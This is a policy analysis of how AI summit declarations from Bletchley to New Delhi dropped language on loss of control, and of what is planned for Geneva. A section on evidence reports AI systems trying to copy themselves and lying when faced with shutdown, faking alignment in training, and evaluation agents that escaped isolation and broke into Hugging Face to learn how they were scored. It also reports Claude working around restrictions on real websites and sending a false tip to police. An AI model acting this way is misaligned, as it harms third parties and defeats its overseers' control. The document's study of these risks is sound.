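Britain had done more than any other government to get loss of control into the summit texts, and the United States had joined both texts that mentioned it. Neither country signed the Paris statement, which left the subject out. British ministers' remarks give a little support to the idea that Britain was holding out for stronger language on safety, but nothing American officials said suggests that the United States was.

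### What Britain said

The British government announced on 11 February 2025 that it agreed with much of the declaration but would not sign it. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes its objections that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it".

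This was the official position. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to the House of Lords on 26 February, the minister Vallance (2025) gave the same two reasons. Twycross (2025), another minister, repeated them almost word for word in a letter to a peer on 24 July. Neither minister gave an example of a harder question. Vallance was also asked whether Britain would suggest amendments, but did not say.

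Loss of control could have been one of the harder questions. Ó hÉigeartaigh's commentary for RUSI quotes Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, whom the prime minister sent to Paris, as calling the loss of "oversight and control" of advanced AI catastrophic and something to avoid at all costs. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, also writing for RUSI, counted the British refusal among the hopeful signs for AI safety.

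But the government's next step suggests that it was thinking mainly of misuse. Within days of the summit, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, quotes the official explanation, which gives chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the risks the institute would focus on. All of these involve a person using AI to do harm. If ministers meant the same thing by "security" in both announcements, they would probably have wanted a passage on weapons and hacking more than a passage on systems that evade oversight.

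Other British explanations were vaguer. A spokesman said the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security" (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*). Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, said there were areas "we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025, *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

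Many people suspected that Britain was simply following Washington. The week before, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British institute, had told Transformer that the draft was not in the new American administration's interest, and that if the Americans declined to sign, Britain should strongly consider declining too. The day before the refusal, Kyle called the United States an "unignorable force" and said that Britain was still "in negotiations", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*.

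Downing Street denied the connection, saying it was "not aware of the US reasons or position". This is hard to believe, since newspapers had been reporting American objections for days. The separate agreements on cybersecurity and sustainability that Britain signed in Paris are better evidence of its independence. The Americans reportedly disliked the word "sustainable", so Britain was not copying their objections, even if it was glad not to be alone in refusing. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* also doubts the "undeniably convenient" explanation that Britain wanted to please Washington and avoid tariffs, and looks for domestic causes.

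### What the Americans reportedly wanted

The United States gave no official reason, according to Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. Its objections are known only from unnamed sources and second-hand accounts.

As the summit opened, Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* reported that the United States was unlikely to sign the text as it stood. It also said the Biden administration had contributed to the drafting. If so, officials who had accepted the Seoul ministers' language on evading oversight later worked on a text that contained no such language, though nobody has reported what they asked for.

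The best-known claim is that the United States told France not to mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. Ó hÉigeartaigh attributes it to a report in The Times on the first day of the summit. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025), a European Policy Centre commentary, lists the same three objections without naming a source. It may rely on the same report, so it should not count as confirmation.

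After the refusal, The Times gave a different account. *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* reported that the Trump administration had opposed the words "inclusive and sustainable" and had pushed to remove such language. The article mentions neither existential risk nor the UN. CSIS, also without naming an official, reported American complaints about multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

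The published statement can be checked against each reported objection:

| Reported American objection | Who reports it | In the published statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | RUSI, citing The Times; Torchio | No, and not in the draft of 30 January |
| The environment | RUSI, citing The Times; Torchio; CSIS | Yes |
| The UN or multilateralism | RUSI, citing The Times; Torchio; CSIS | Yes |
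| "Inclusive and sustainable" | The Times after the refusal; CSIS | Yes, including in the title |

France therefore kept most of what Washington reportedly wanted to remove. It could easily have agreed to leave out existential risk, because neither France's plans of November 2024 nor the draft of 30 January mentioned it. American officials might have made the demand privately before 30 January, but Trump had taken office only ten days earlier.

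Even if the press account is right and mentions of existential risk were banned, the Paris text could still have addressed loss of control. The passages on it agreed at Bletchley Park and Seoul did not use the word "existential". A ban would therefore not explain why the Paris text has no similar passage.

### Vance's speech

Before the summit, Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported, citing three unnamed sources, that Vice President JD Vance would lead a delegation without technical staff from the American safety institute. On 11 February Vance told the leaders, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and said he would talk about AI opportunity instead. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, praised the speech as a rejection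 of Europe's precautionary approach to regulation.

Vance argued that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the extracts in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025). He said that nobody would win the future of AI by "handwringing about safety". He also said that American technology would remain the world's gold standard and that the administration would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American companies.

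Vance used "safety" largely as another word for regulation. The Times reports that he attacked two European laws by name, the Digital Services Act and the General Data Protection Regulation, which cover online content and personal data. A government could repeal both without affecting anyone's ability to control an advanced AI system. The speech shows that the administration disliked the politics of AI safety, but Vance did not argue in it that people will keep control of AI.

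When leaders talked about control, they meant people using AI to control other people, rather than humans losing control of AI. Vance warned of large companies using AI "to censor or control users' thoughts". Macron wanted rules to stop people using AI for "mass control", Agence Europe reported. But he disagreed with Vance about regulation, arguing that without some of it people would lose trust in AI and reject it.

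### Safety on the programme

French officials had been sceptical of the Bletchley agenda for some time. France's AI commission, which Anne Bouverot co-chaired before becoming Macron's envoy, called existential risks from powerful AI hypothetical in its report (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Shortly before the Paris summit, Bouverot told an interviewer that there was no current evidence that an AI system could escape human control, and described the time of the Bletchley summit as a bit of a "science fiction moment".

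Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* shortened this to a dismissal of existential risk as "science fiction". That is a fair summary of Bouverot's attitude, but it leaves out the more interesting part, which was a claim about evidence, specifically about loss of control.

Accounts of the opening address also differ. Ó hÉigeartaigh recalled that delegates were told that existential risk could be dismissed as science fiction. In the milder summary by techUK, a British trade association, Bouverot spoke of the need "to move from science fiction to real-world applications" and quoted Marie Curie on understanding things instead of fearing them. Bouverot did not want to drop risk altogether. She told AFP, in a report carried by The News, that the organisers didn't want to spend their time "talking only about the risks".

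Company leaders supplied much of the optimism on the main stage. "The biggest risk could be missing out," said Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). CSIS reported that none of the companies that had promised safety frameworks in Seoul presented one at the event. They talked about innovation and showed new products. The organisers confined discussion of the International AI Safety Report to what both Transformer and Ó hÉigeartaigh call a back room.

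People who wanted to discuss loss of control had to do so at side events, and many did. CSIS counted around 100 side events over about ten days, some run by the French government and some independent, and a few concentrated on people losing control of frontier AI. At one of these, AI Safety Connect, a government school in Dubai launched a platform for cataloguing AI safety tools with support from the Future of Life Institute. Researchers were still interested in the subject, but most of the leaders who would sign the statement did not attend these discussions.

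### The case for the change

Supporters of the Paris text thought governments had spent two summits on the wrong problem. Writing in *Expert Comment*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI called the statement a "welcome shift" away from talk of existential threats. It addressed sustainability, human rights, inclusion and the future of work, which matter to people whether or not anyone builds a system that can resist its operators.

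A commentary published by eTrade for all, a partnership on digital trade for development, went further and called the summit a triumph of "clarity and purpose". It praised the shift in attention from speculative risks to jobs, the economy and the public good. It also said that to "note" the companies' safety commitments, as the statement did, was just short of ignoring them. Critics of the statement read the verb the same way, but disagreed with the commentary about whether the neglect was a mistake.

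A further, practical argument is that most governments have no frontier developer to supervise and few officials who could test a model for deception, but all of them have workers, consumers and an electricity supply. A ministry in Nairobi can do something about the jobs of people who label data for AI companies, but developers in San Francisco may have no interest in its opinion on alignment. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who attended the summit, described the chance to discuss what people want from the technology as "like a breath of fresh air", in contrast to the calls for acceleration from Silicon Valley and Washington (Acemoglu, 2025).

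The second argument was wider participation. More than 100 countries took part, and the African Union Commission signed. According to the Carnegie Endowment, France had reason to resist the American and British emphasis on security, because governments might accept strict controls in exchange for access to AI and end up leaving its development to a few countries. Developing countries had an interest in avoiding that.

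However, CSIS overstated how exclusive the earlier texts had been. It counted only the 11 signatories of the Seoul leaders' declaration and left out the ministers' statement, which several developing countries had joined. A larger group could still have addressed loss of control, although more governments would have been able to object.

The third argument concerned who benefits from safety rules. Vance told the summit that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. A licensing system that costs $10 million a year to comply with would barely affect a firm the size of Google but could put a start-up out of business. Tasioulas and colleagues took the point seriously, noting that large technology companies often call for regulation in the name of safety and stand to gain if it keeps competitors out.

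They were less sure that Vance meant it. Vance had once called for the break-up of Google, but the Trump administration seemed to be retreating from strict competition policy. The United States had also declined to sign the Paris statement, which listed "avoiding market concentration" as a priority.

The argument about incumbents is a good reason to examine particular rules, but a much weaker reason to leave a hazard out of a non-binding text, which imposes no costs on a start-up or anyone else. Not all the incumbents in Paris were demanding safety rules, either. Pichai, who runs one of the largest, used his time on stage to warn about missing out.

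MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, made the case more carefully. MacCarthy argued that fears of AI escaping control were far-fetched and had distracted governments from the "real and urgent" dangers of advanced models: helping amateurs make chemical or biological weapons, spreading disinformation and enabling cyberattacks. MacCarthy wanted government institutes to keep testing frontier models for these dangers, and regretted that Britain and the United States had not signed.

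But the Paris statement does not follow this advice. It leaves out the misuse of models to make weapons along with loss of control.

### The case against it

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", Transformer reported. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a campaign group, said the draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Their complaint was that governments had let their Seoul plan to set thresholds for severe risks lapse without explanation.

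They also abandoned the work at what critics considered the worst possible time. Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed to remarkable progress in the previous three months on difficult tests of mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) was troubled that safety had become an afterthought while capabilities were accelerating. If risks grow with capabilities, a text agreed in February 2025 should have been stronger than one from May 2024.

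*'Devoid of any meaning'*, Davies's article for Euronews, reports a statement in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Amodei had predicted that AI would be better than people at almost everything by 2030 at the latest, and he wanted more urgency. He runs an incumbent AI company, the kind Vance was suspicious of. He wanted the next summit to deal with keeping democracies in the lead, the risks of AI, and economic disruption. A race between democracies and their rivals could make it harder for anyone to slow down over a safety problem.

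Torchio, for the EPC, regretted the absence of substantial safety commitments so soon after the International AI Safety Report came out. But Torchio did not want to return to a safety-only agenda, and saw a chance for Europe in combining safety with growth. Ó hÉigeartaigh, by contrast, argued that trying to fit extreme risks, inclusion and economic growth into one summit would produce watered-down texts on all of them. He thought governments should therefore handle the security of frontier AI in a separate process with the relevant experts.

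Several people who cared mostly about present harms were also unhappy with the statement, which counts against the claim that Paris dropped distant dangers to focus on immediate ones. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that the statement did not adequately address "real-world risks and harms". Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank, thought the signatories had "just committed to talking more" about fundamental rights. Galissaire blamed the search for a lowest common denominator among so many countries, but looked forward to the observatory on AI's energy use.

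The text supports these criticisms. The case for turning to present harms was reasonable, but the participants promised little on those harms beyond further study and discussion.

### Was loss of control speculative?

Whether Bouverot's remark about evidence was accurate depends on which claim it is taken to make. No AI system had ended up beyond human control with no clear way back by February 2025, and none has since. But researchers had already published results by then that made it hard to maintain that nothing suggested this could happen.

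In December 2024 Apollo Research had put several leading models in a fictional scenario in which they faced shutdown. Some tried and failed to copy themselves to another server, and sometimes lied when researchers asked about it. The same month, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, reported that a version of Anthropic's model Claude had strategically misled its developers during training. A sceptic could fairly reply that researchers had built these situations to see whether a model would misbehave.

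*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* provides evidence for judging that reply. Three of its authors independently rated 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025 on whether each measured what it claimed to, covered all of it, and would apply outside the laboratory. They looked for eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, and judged the hazard "weakly plausible" overall. The label describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the hazard.

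Of the properties examined, strategic deception had the broadest support. Two studies of self-copying had conflicting results, so the paper classed that property as "speculative". The evidence was slightly against models understanding their own situation. No study scored highly on whether its findings would apply in real use. The first two authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, so they had no obvious motive to understate the evidence.

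The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published a year after the Paris summit, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control but were improving in relevant ways, such as working autonomously. It also warned that models were getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

Later incidents were not staged to provoke misbehaviour of this kind. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the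 evaluation was scored.

The agents got around the isolation people had imposed, in pursuit of a goal nobody had meant to give them. The ministers in Seoul had called this "safeguard circumvention". OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot". Because the target was a real company's systems, the old objection about artificial laboratory scenarios no longer fully applies.

The incident still did not meet the safety report's definition of loss of control, because people were able to regain control. The evaluation also involved hacking, so the agents' choice of target was more surprising than their readiness to attack something. The agents were pursuing a better score, which is quite different from pursuing survival or power, although the difference may not have mattered to the company they broke into.

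Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less dramatic behaviour. During tests and internal work, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

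In July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, so little harm came of it. But the model did not need to deceive anyone to escape oversight for two months, the time Anthropic took to detect and report the incident. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The incidents of 2026 confirm the modest claim in the Seoul ministers' statement that a system's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" could be dangerous. They are little evidence of the odds of a catastrophe, and no evidence of what French officials should have known in February 2025. They are also almost no evidence about passive loss of control, which would not involve a break-in that someone could investigate. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* left that possibility out of its review.

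## The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 and what has followed

The AI Impact Summit declaration, published on 21 February 2026, is further from the early summit texts than the Paris statement was. The Paris statement contains "safety" four times and "risks" once, and includes praise for the summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul. The full text of *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) mentions no earlier summit and does not contain the words "safety", "risks", "control", "oversight", "harm" or "frontier".

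### The seven pillars

India organised the summit around seven themes, or "chakras", and the declaration has a short section on each. Most sections begin with a general remark on what AI could do for people and end with a voluntary project:

| Pillar | Project |
|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | a charter on access to basic AI resources |
| Economic Growth and Social Good | a platform for copying successful uses of AI |
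| Secure and Trusted AI | a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices |
| Science | a network of institutions that use AI in research |
| Access for Social Empowerment | a platform for exchanging experience |
| Human Capital | principles for reskilling and a playbook on training workers |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | principles on efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure |

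The participants "take note" of most of these projects, so governments could endorse the declaration without joining them. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) report in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, that only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the charter on AI resources. The consultancy DGA Group adds in *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) that the EU reportedly withheld support from some projects because it thought they duplicated United Nations work.

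Some press accounts describe a fuller text than the one India published. Fortune wrote that the declaration's ambitions included "ethical safeguards and transparency". An AFP report in Free Malaysia Today, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), found a "cautious tone on AI safety risks", from surveillance to new pathogens. The published text contains no mention of ethics, transparency, surveillance or pathogens.

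The New Delhi declaration also leaves out human rights. The Paris text, in the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, called for AI that is "human rights based" and "ethical". The New Delhi drafters therefore left out much more than safety, including most of the language that a critic could have quoted against a government or a company.

### "Potential security aspects"

Only the section "Secure and Trusted AI" has any bearing on loss of control. In it, the participants note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They also recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest".

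None of this is loss-of-control language. The participants did not specify what the security aspects relate to, and "potential" leaves open whether there are any. Security in AI systems usually means protection from outsiders, such as a thief who copies a model's weights or a hacker who takes over a company's chatbot. An AI agent that switches off its own monitor is a different problem, which protection from outsiders would not solve.

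The participants also wanted AI to be "robust", which roughly means that it keeps working in unfamiliar conditions. This does not help much against loss of control either, because an agent that could still evade its monitor in unfamiliar conditions would count as robust.

At Bletchley Park, the countries had encouraged companies to be open about their plans to prevent "issues of control". In New Delhi, they recognised that voluntary measures by industry were important but did not ask for any in particular.

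In New Delhi, the drafters also changed the agreed phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" to "secure, trustworthy and robust". Keeping "safe" would have required no new negotiation, so someone very probably chose to remove it.

### From "safe" to "secure"

The pillar's working group had a different name, "Safe and Trusted AI", according to Singh and colleagues and the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*, which lists all seven groups. According to DGA Group, the collection of tools was originally going to be called the "AI Safety Commons" and became the "Trusted AI Commons" during the negotiations. The reference to safety was thus dropped from both names, which is unlikely to be an accident.

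Both changes came before 10 February, since the draft of that date in the Council of the EU's papers already has the new names. The cover page calls the draft "revised", so at least one earlier version existed, but it is not public. The EU is unlikely to have joined the talks much before mid-January, because the Austrian Parliament's register entry for the Council of the European Union's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) is dated 15 January, for a meeting a week later. By 13 February officials had circulated the same wording for the EU's approval in the Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026).

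It is not known who asked for the changes. DGA Group says some provisions "appear to have been softened under external pressure" but does not name a government. It also points out that "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, is missing from the text.

The United States is the most obvious possible source of the changes. American officials had reportedly objected to the word "inclusive" in Paris, and they had since removed "safety" from the name of their institute. But the American government did not avoid the language of safety entirely. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary by participants in the summit, cites American guidance of April 2025 for federal agencies to prioritise AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient". Britain had also replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name. India could have made the changes itself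 to avoid an argument.

The New Delhi text names no security threat. The countries at Bletchley Park had already been especially concerned about cybersecurity, and the ministers in Seoul had written about chemical and biological weapons. Singh and colleagues are therefore generous in describing the New Delhi result as India broadening the earlier focus on safety to include security.

### Who endorsed it

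India had planned to publish the declaration on Friday 20 February but released it late on Saturday. Its government said it had waited to get as many signatories as possible. Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026) reports that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said on Friday that there were more than 70 signatories and that he hoped to pass 80. The wording had been settled for at least a week, so the extra day was spent collecting signatories.

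The United States, China, Russia, Britain and the rest of the G7 all endorsed the declaration, as did Iran, Israel, Ukraine and Cuba. The list of endorsers published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, includes 26 of the 28 countries that first joined the Bletchley Declaration (all but Nigeria and Türkiye) and 25 of the 27 that joined the ministers' statement in Seoul.

Published totals differ, mostly because governments kept joining. An Indian government notice, NeGD's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, refers to the latecomers in its title. If each count includes the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, the numbers fit together:

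| Countries | With the two organisations | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 86 | 88 | Free Malaysia Today (86); Fortune (88) |
| 87 | 89 | Embassy of India, Belgrade |
| 89 | 91 | EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter (89 and two organisations); CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (91) |
| 90 | 92 | India's Ministry of External Affairs |

The Global Government Forum's count of 89 countries and the EU would match the third row if that row left out the UN fund. Singh and colleagues at one point give 92 countries plus the two organisations, probably because they counted the organisations twice.

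Countries could endorse the declaration without being much involved in the summit, as China did. The newsletter article *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* quotes a participant who found Chinese participation "almost nonexistent", because the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year.

### What changed for Washington and London

The American and British objections to the Paris statement make a useful checklist for the New Delhi text:

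| Objection in Paris | What the New Delhi declaration contains |
|---|---|
| United States (reported): "inclusive and sustainable" | neither word |
| United States (reported): the environment | energy efficiency, and AI's demands on natural resources |
| United States (reported): the UN or multilateralism | no mention of the UN; "international cooperation" and "national sovereignty" |
| United States (reported): existential risk | nothing, as in Paris |
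| Britain: too little clarity on global governance | the word "governance" does not appear |
| Britain: harder questions on national security | "potential security aspects" |

The declaration closely fits the United States' position. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He could endorse the declaration the next day without contradicting himself. Brookings concludes that Washington may be open to cooperation as long as it is voluntary and non-binding.

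The United States also had reasons outside the text to sign. On the Friday it signed a separate declaration with India, promising an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", Free Malaysia Today reported. India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains. After a period of friction over Russian oil, it would have been odd for Washington to snub its host over a text that imposed no obligations.

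The British endorsement is harder to explain. If ministers refused to sign in Paris because the statement was too weak on national security, they should have objected even more to this one. Perhaps they found a text that ignored global governance easier to accept than one that handled it badly. The American position may also have mattered more in 2025 than Downing Street admitted. Britain's signature in New Delhi does not prove this, but it makes the official reasons for refusing in Paris look incomplete.

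Broad support meant weaker language on control, but the number of countries was not the only reason. The United States and China both backed the Bletchley Declaration, which included a sentence on issues of control. India wanted both countries' support again in 2026, but by then the US government disliked the whole subject.

The endorsers disagreed about what they had endorsed. On the day Kratsios rejected global governance, the European Commission said in *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) that the EU's endorsement would reaffirm its commitment to "strengthening global AI governance".

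### What the companies promised

Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian developer Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also promised to test their systems better in under-represented languages and cultures, with "flexibility" in how they do so, according to the Global Government Forum.

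Neither of these commitments is about control, though Fortune put them under the heading "A pair of safety commitments". The statistics could help indirectly. If they showed people handing more and more decisions to AI without checking the results, that would be evidence of a drift towards passive loss of control. But the companies did not promise to look for this, and they will decide what to publish.

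The New Delhi commitments include nothing like the promise companies made in Seoul to hold back a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. In Paris, governments noted the Seoul promises, but the New Delhi declaration does not mention them.

### Reactions

Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune that people had discussed loss of control and other risks "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome did not include these risks. Brookings gave a similar account. Yoshua Bengio presented the new edition of the International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, and several groups held sessions on safety and testing. Much of the discussion was about how hard it is to test models that are too capable for existing benchmarks.

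Stuart Russell, who had condemned the Paris summit, was much milder about New Delhi. Russell told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that the most important thing was "that there are any commitments at all". Russell wanted governments to build on them with binding law. The New Delhi text contains less about safety than the Paris one, so the milder verdict probably reflects lower expectations.

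Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which campaigns mainly on the harm AI does today, criticised the declaration more harshly. Kak called it "another round of generic voluntary promises" and took the American endorsement as a sign that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". Kak complained that governments had not dealt with present harms either.

India's IT ministry welcomed what it called "a broad-based global consensus on leveraging AI for economic growth and social good". Vaishnaw had been more willing than the declaration's drafters to talk about danger. According to the Global Government Forum, he called in the opening speech for countries to find "collective solutions for mitigating risks" and to put human safety and dignity at the heart of AI.

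Supporters of India's agenda, including Singh and colleagues, argue that the leading developers of frontier models should not shape the rules alone, and that a summit can legitimately work on getting AI to people who lack it before the safety questions are settled. For example, a threshold for self-copying does not help a farmer in Bihar who could use a crop-advice system in Maithili. Many governments agree. Organisers of a UN meeting on AI in July 2026 received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

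This is a good reason to have seven pillars, but it does much less to justify how little the third contains, since India had joined a ministers' statement in Seoul that covered both subjects. The declaration also contains little about its supporters' own concerns. Fortune pointed out that it avoided the issue of computing power and expertise being concentrated in a few countries and companies.

People at the summit did talk about control, but they often meant control over access to AI. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, argued that every government and hospital needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button" of the AI it relies on. He worried that a foreign supplier would switch the AI off, whereas participants at Bletchley Park had wanted an off-switch so that people could stop an AI system.

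### The next summit

Switzerland will host the next summit at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Swissinfo reported that President Guy Parmelin made the offer in New Delhi and that the United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028.

The theme of the 2027 Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a press release of 12 August, gives two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". It also names Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as the government's delegate for the summit.

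The word "safe" has returned, but it describes how people use AI. That could cover people who delegate too much to it. It fits active loss of control badly, because careful use is of limited help when people can no longer control the system.

The Swiss government set this direction after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and before Anthropic reported in October what Claude had done on real websites. Neither the press release nor the official summary, *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, mentions loss of control or any incident. The summary was unchanged in late November. It describes the plans as "sufficiently open to accommodate developments in a rapidly evolving field", which would allow the organisers to add the subject.

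Papers from before the summer are no different. In April the Swiss organisations GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace gave officials the results of a consultation, *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026). It drew on 52 substantive written replies and a roundtable of 42 people, which two Swiss ambassadors helped to moderate. The recommended priorities were trusted infrastructure, practical governance tools, AI literacy, human rights and help for smaller states. "Control" refers to control over data, infrastructure and supply chains. Some contributors wanted common approaches to safety evaluation and a standard format for reporting incidents. These could be useful for loss of control, though nobody proposed them for that purpose. Many contributors were tired of declarations and wanted the summit to produce tools instead.

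La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that in early July the responsible minister, Albert Rösti, listed the threats governments should recognise: arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions.

As of early December 2026, the public papers for Geneva still do not address loss of control, despite the year's incidents. There is still time to add it, since Geneva is more than six months away and France's plans for Paris were fairly fixed only eleven weeks before that summit. Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates both joined the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement, so neither would have to accept anything new. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, Thomas Schneider, one of the ambassadors at the roundtable, has promised to build on the outcomes of all four earlier summits, which include the Seoul paragraph on evading oversight.

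In September, the heads of AI companies spoke to the UN Security Council about loss of control, and Bengio called for frontier AI to be licensed (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The next day, three civil society groups, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, published their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). It refers to researchers' warnings that AI could escape human control and urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable versions of themselves.

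The Swiss organisers are inviting researchers and civil society groups to preparatory events called "Road to Geneva", where they could raise loss of control. Such groups also raised it at side events in Paris and New Delhi, but neither summit's final text included it.

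## Why the wording changed and where it survived

Governments already had wording on loss of control that they could have reused at the Paris and New Delhi summits, but they left it out both times. No host has explained the omission on the record. The summits differed in their hosts, dates and signatories, which makes some explanations more likely than others.

### The five texts side by side

The word counts in this table come from the official copies that the UK government, the Australian government, the Prime Minister of Canada and India's Ministry of External Affairs published. The counts include plurals and compounds such as "risk-based" but exclude titles and headings.

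| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul leaders, 2024 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did they name the hazard? | "unintended issues of control" | no | "evade human oversight" | no | no |
| How could it arise? | poor alignment with human intent | not covered | evading safeguards, deception, self-copying, misalignment | not covered | not covered |
| How grave is it? | part of a "catastrophic" potential | not covered | "severe" | not covered | not covered |
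| What did they undertake? | joint research on frontier risks | a network of safety institutes | proposals on severe-risk thresholds | nothing on frontier risks | nothing on frontier risks |
| Who signed? | 28 countries, EU | 10 countries, EU | 27 countries, EU | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | 90 countries, EU, a UN fund |
| United States / China | yes / yes | yes / no | yes / no | no / yes | yes / yes |
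| "control" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "oversight" | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| "misalignment" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "risk" | 18 | 4 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| "safety" | 12 | 8 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| "innovation" | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The words "risk" and "safety" appear a combined 42 times in the Seoul ministers' statement, five times in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi declaration. Length accounts for only some of this difference. The Seoul statement is about twice as long as the Paris one, which is about as long as the New Delhi declaration.

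The ministers in Seoul used the word "innovation" most, and it is no more frequent in the New Delhi text than in the Paris one. These comparisons do not support the conclusion that governments stopped talking about safety and started talking about innovation.

Word counts can also mislead. A search for "control" finds nothing in the ministers' statement, which has the strongest loss-of-control language of all. The Bletchley Declaration uses "oversight" once, in the routine sense, in a list with privacy and fairness. Two of the Seoul leaders' four uses of "risk" are in "risk-based", which describes a style of regulation. Counts cannot show how firmly governments committed themselves on a subject or why they stopped mentioning it.

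### The host's agenda

France settled on its themes well before the American election of November 2024. Singh and Verdier, who co-chaired the working group on AI governance, wrote that it met for seven months to prepare, so it must have started around July 2024. President Macron's envoys had been collecting proposals since June. Around the time of the Seoul summit, French officials were already telling CSIS that safety would be one of five topics.

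A broad agenda does not rule out a sentence on control, however, since the ministers in Seoul had both.

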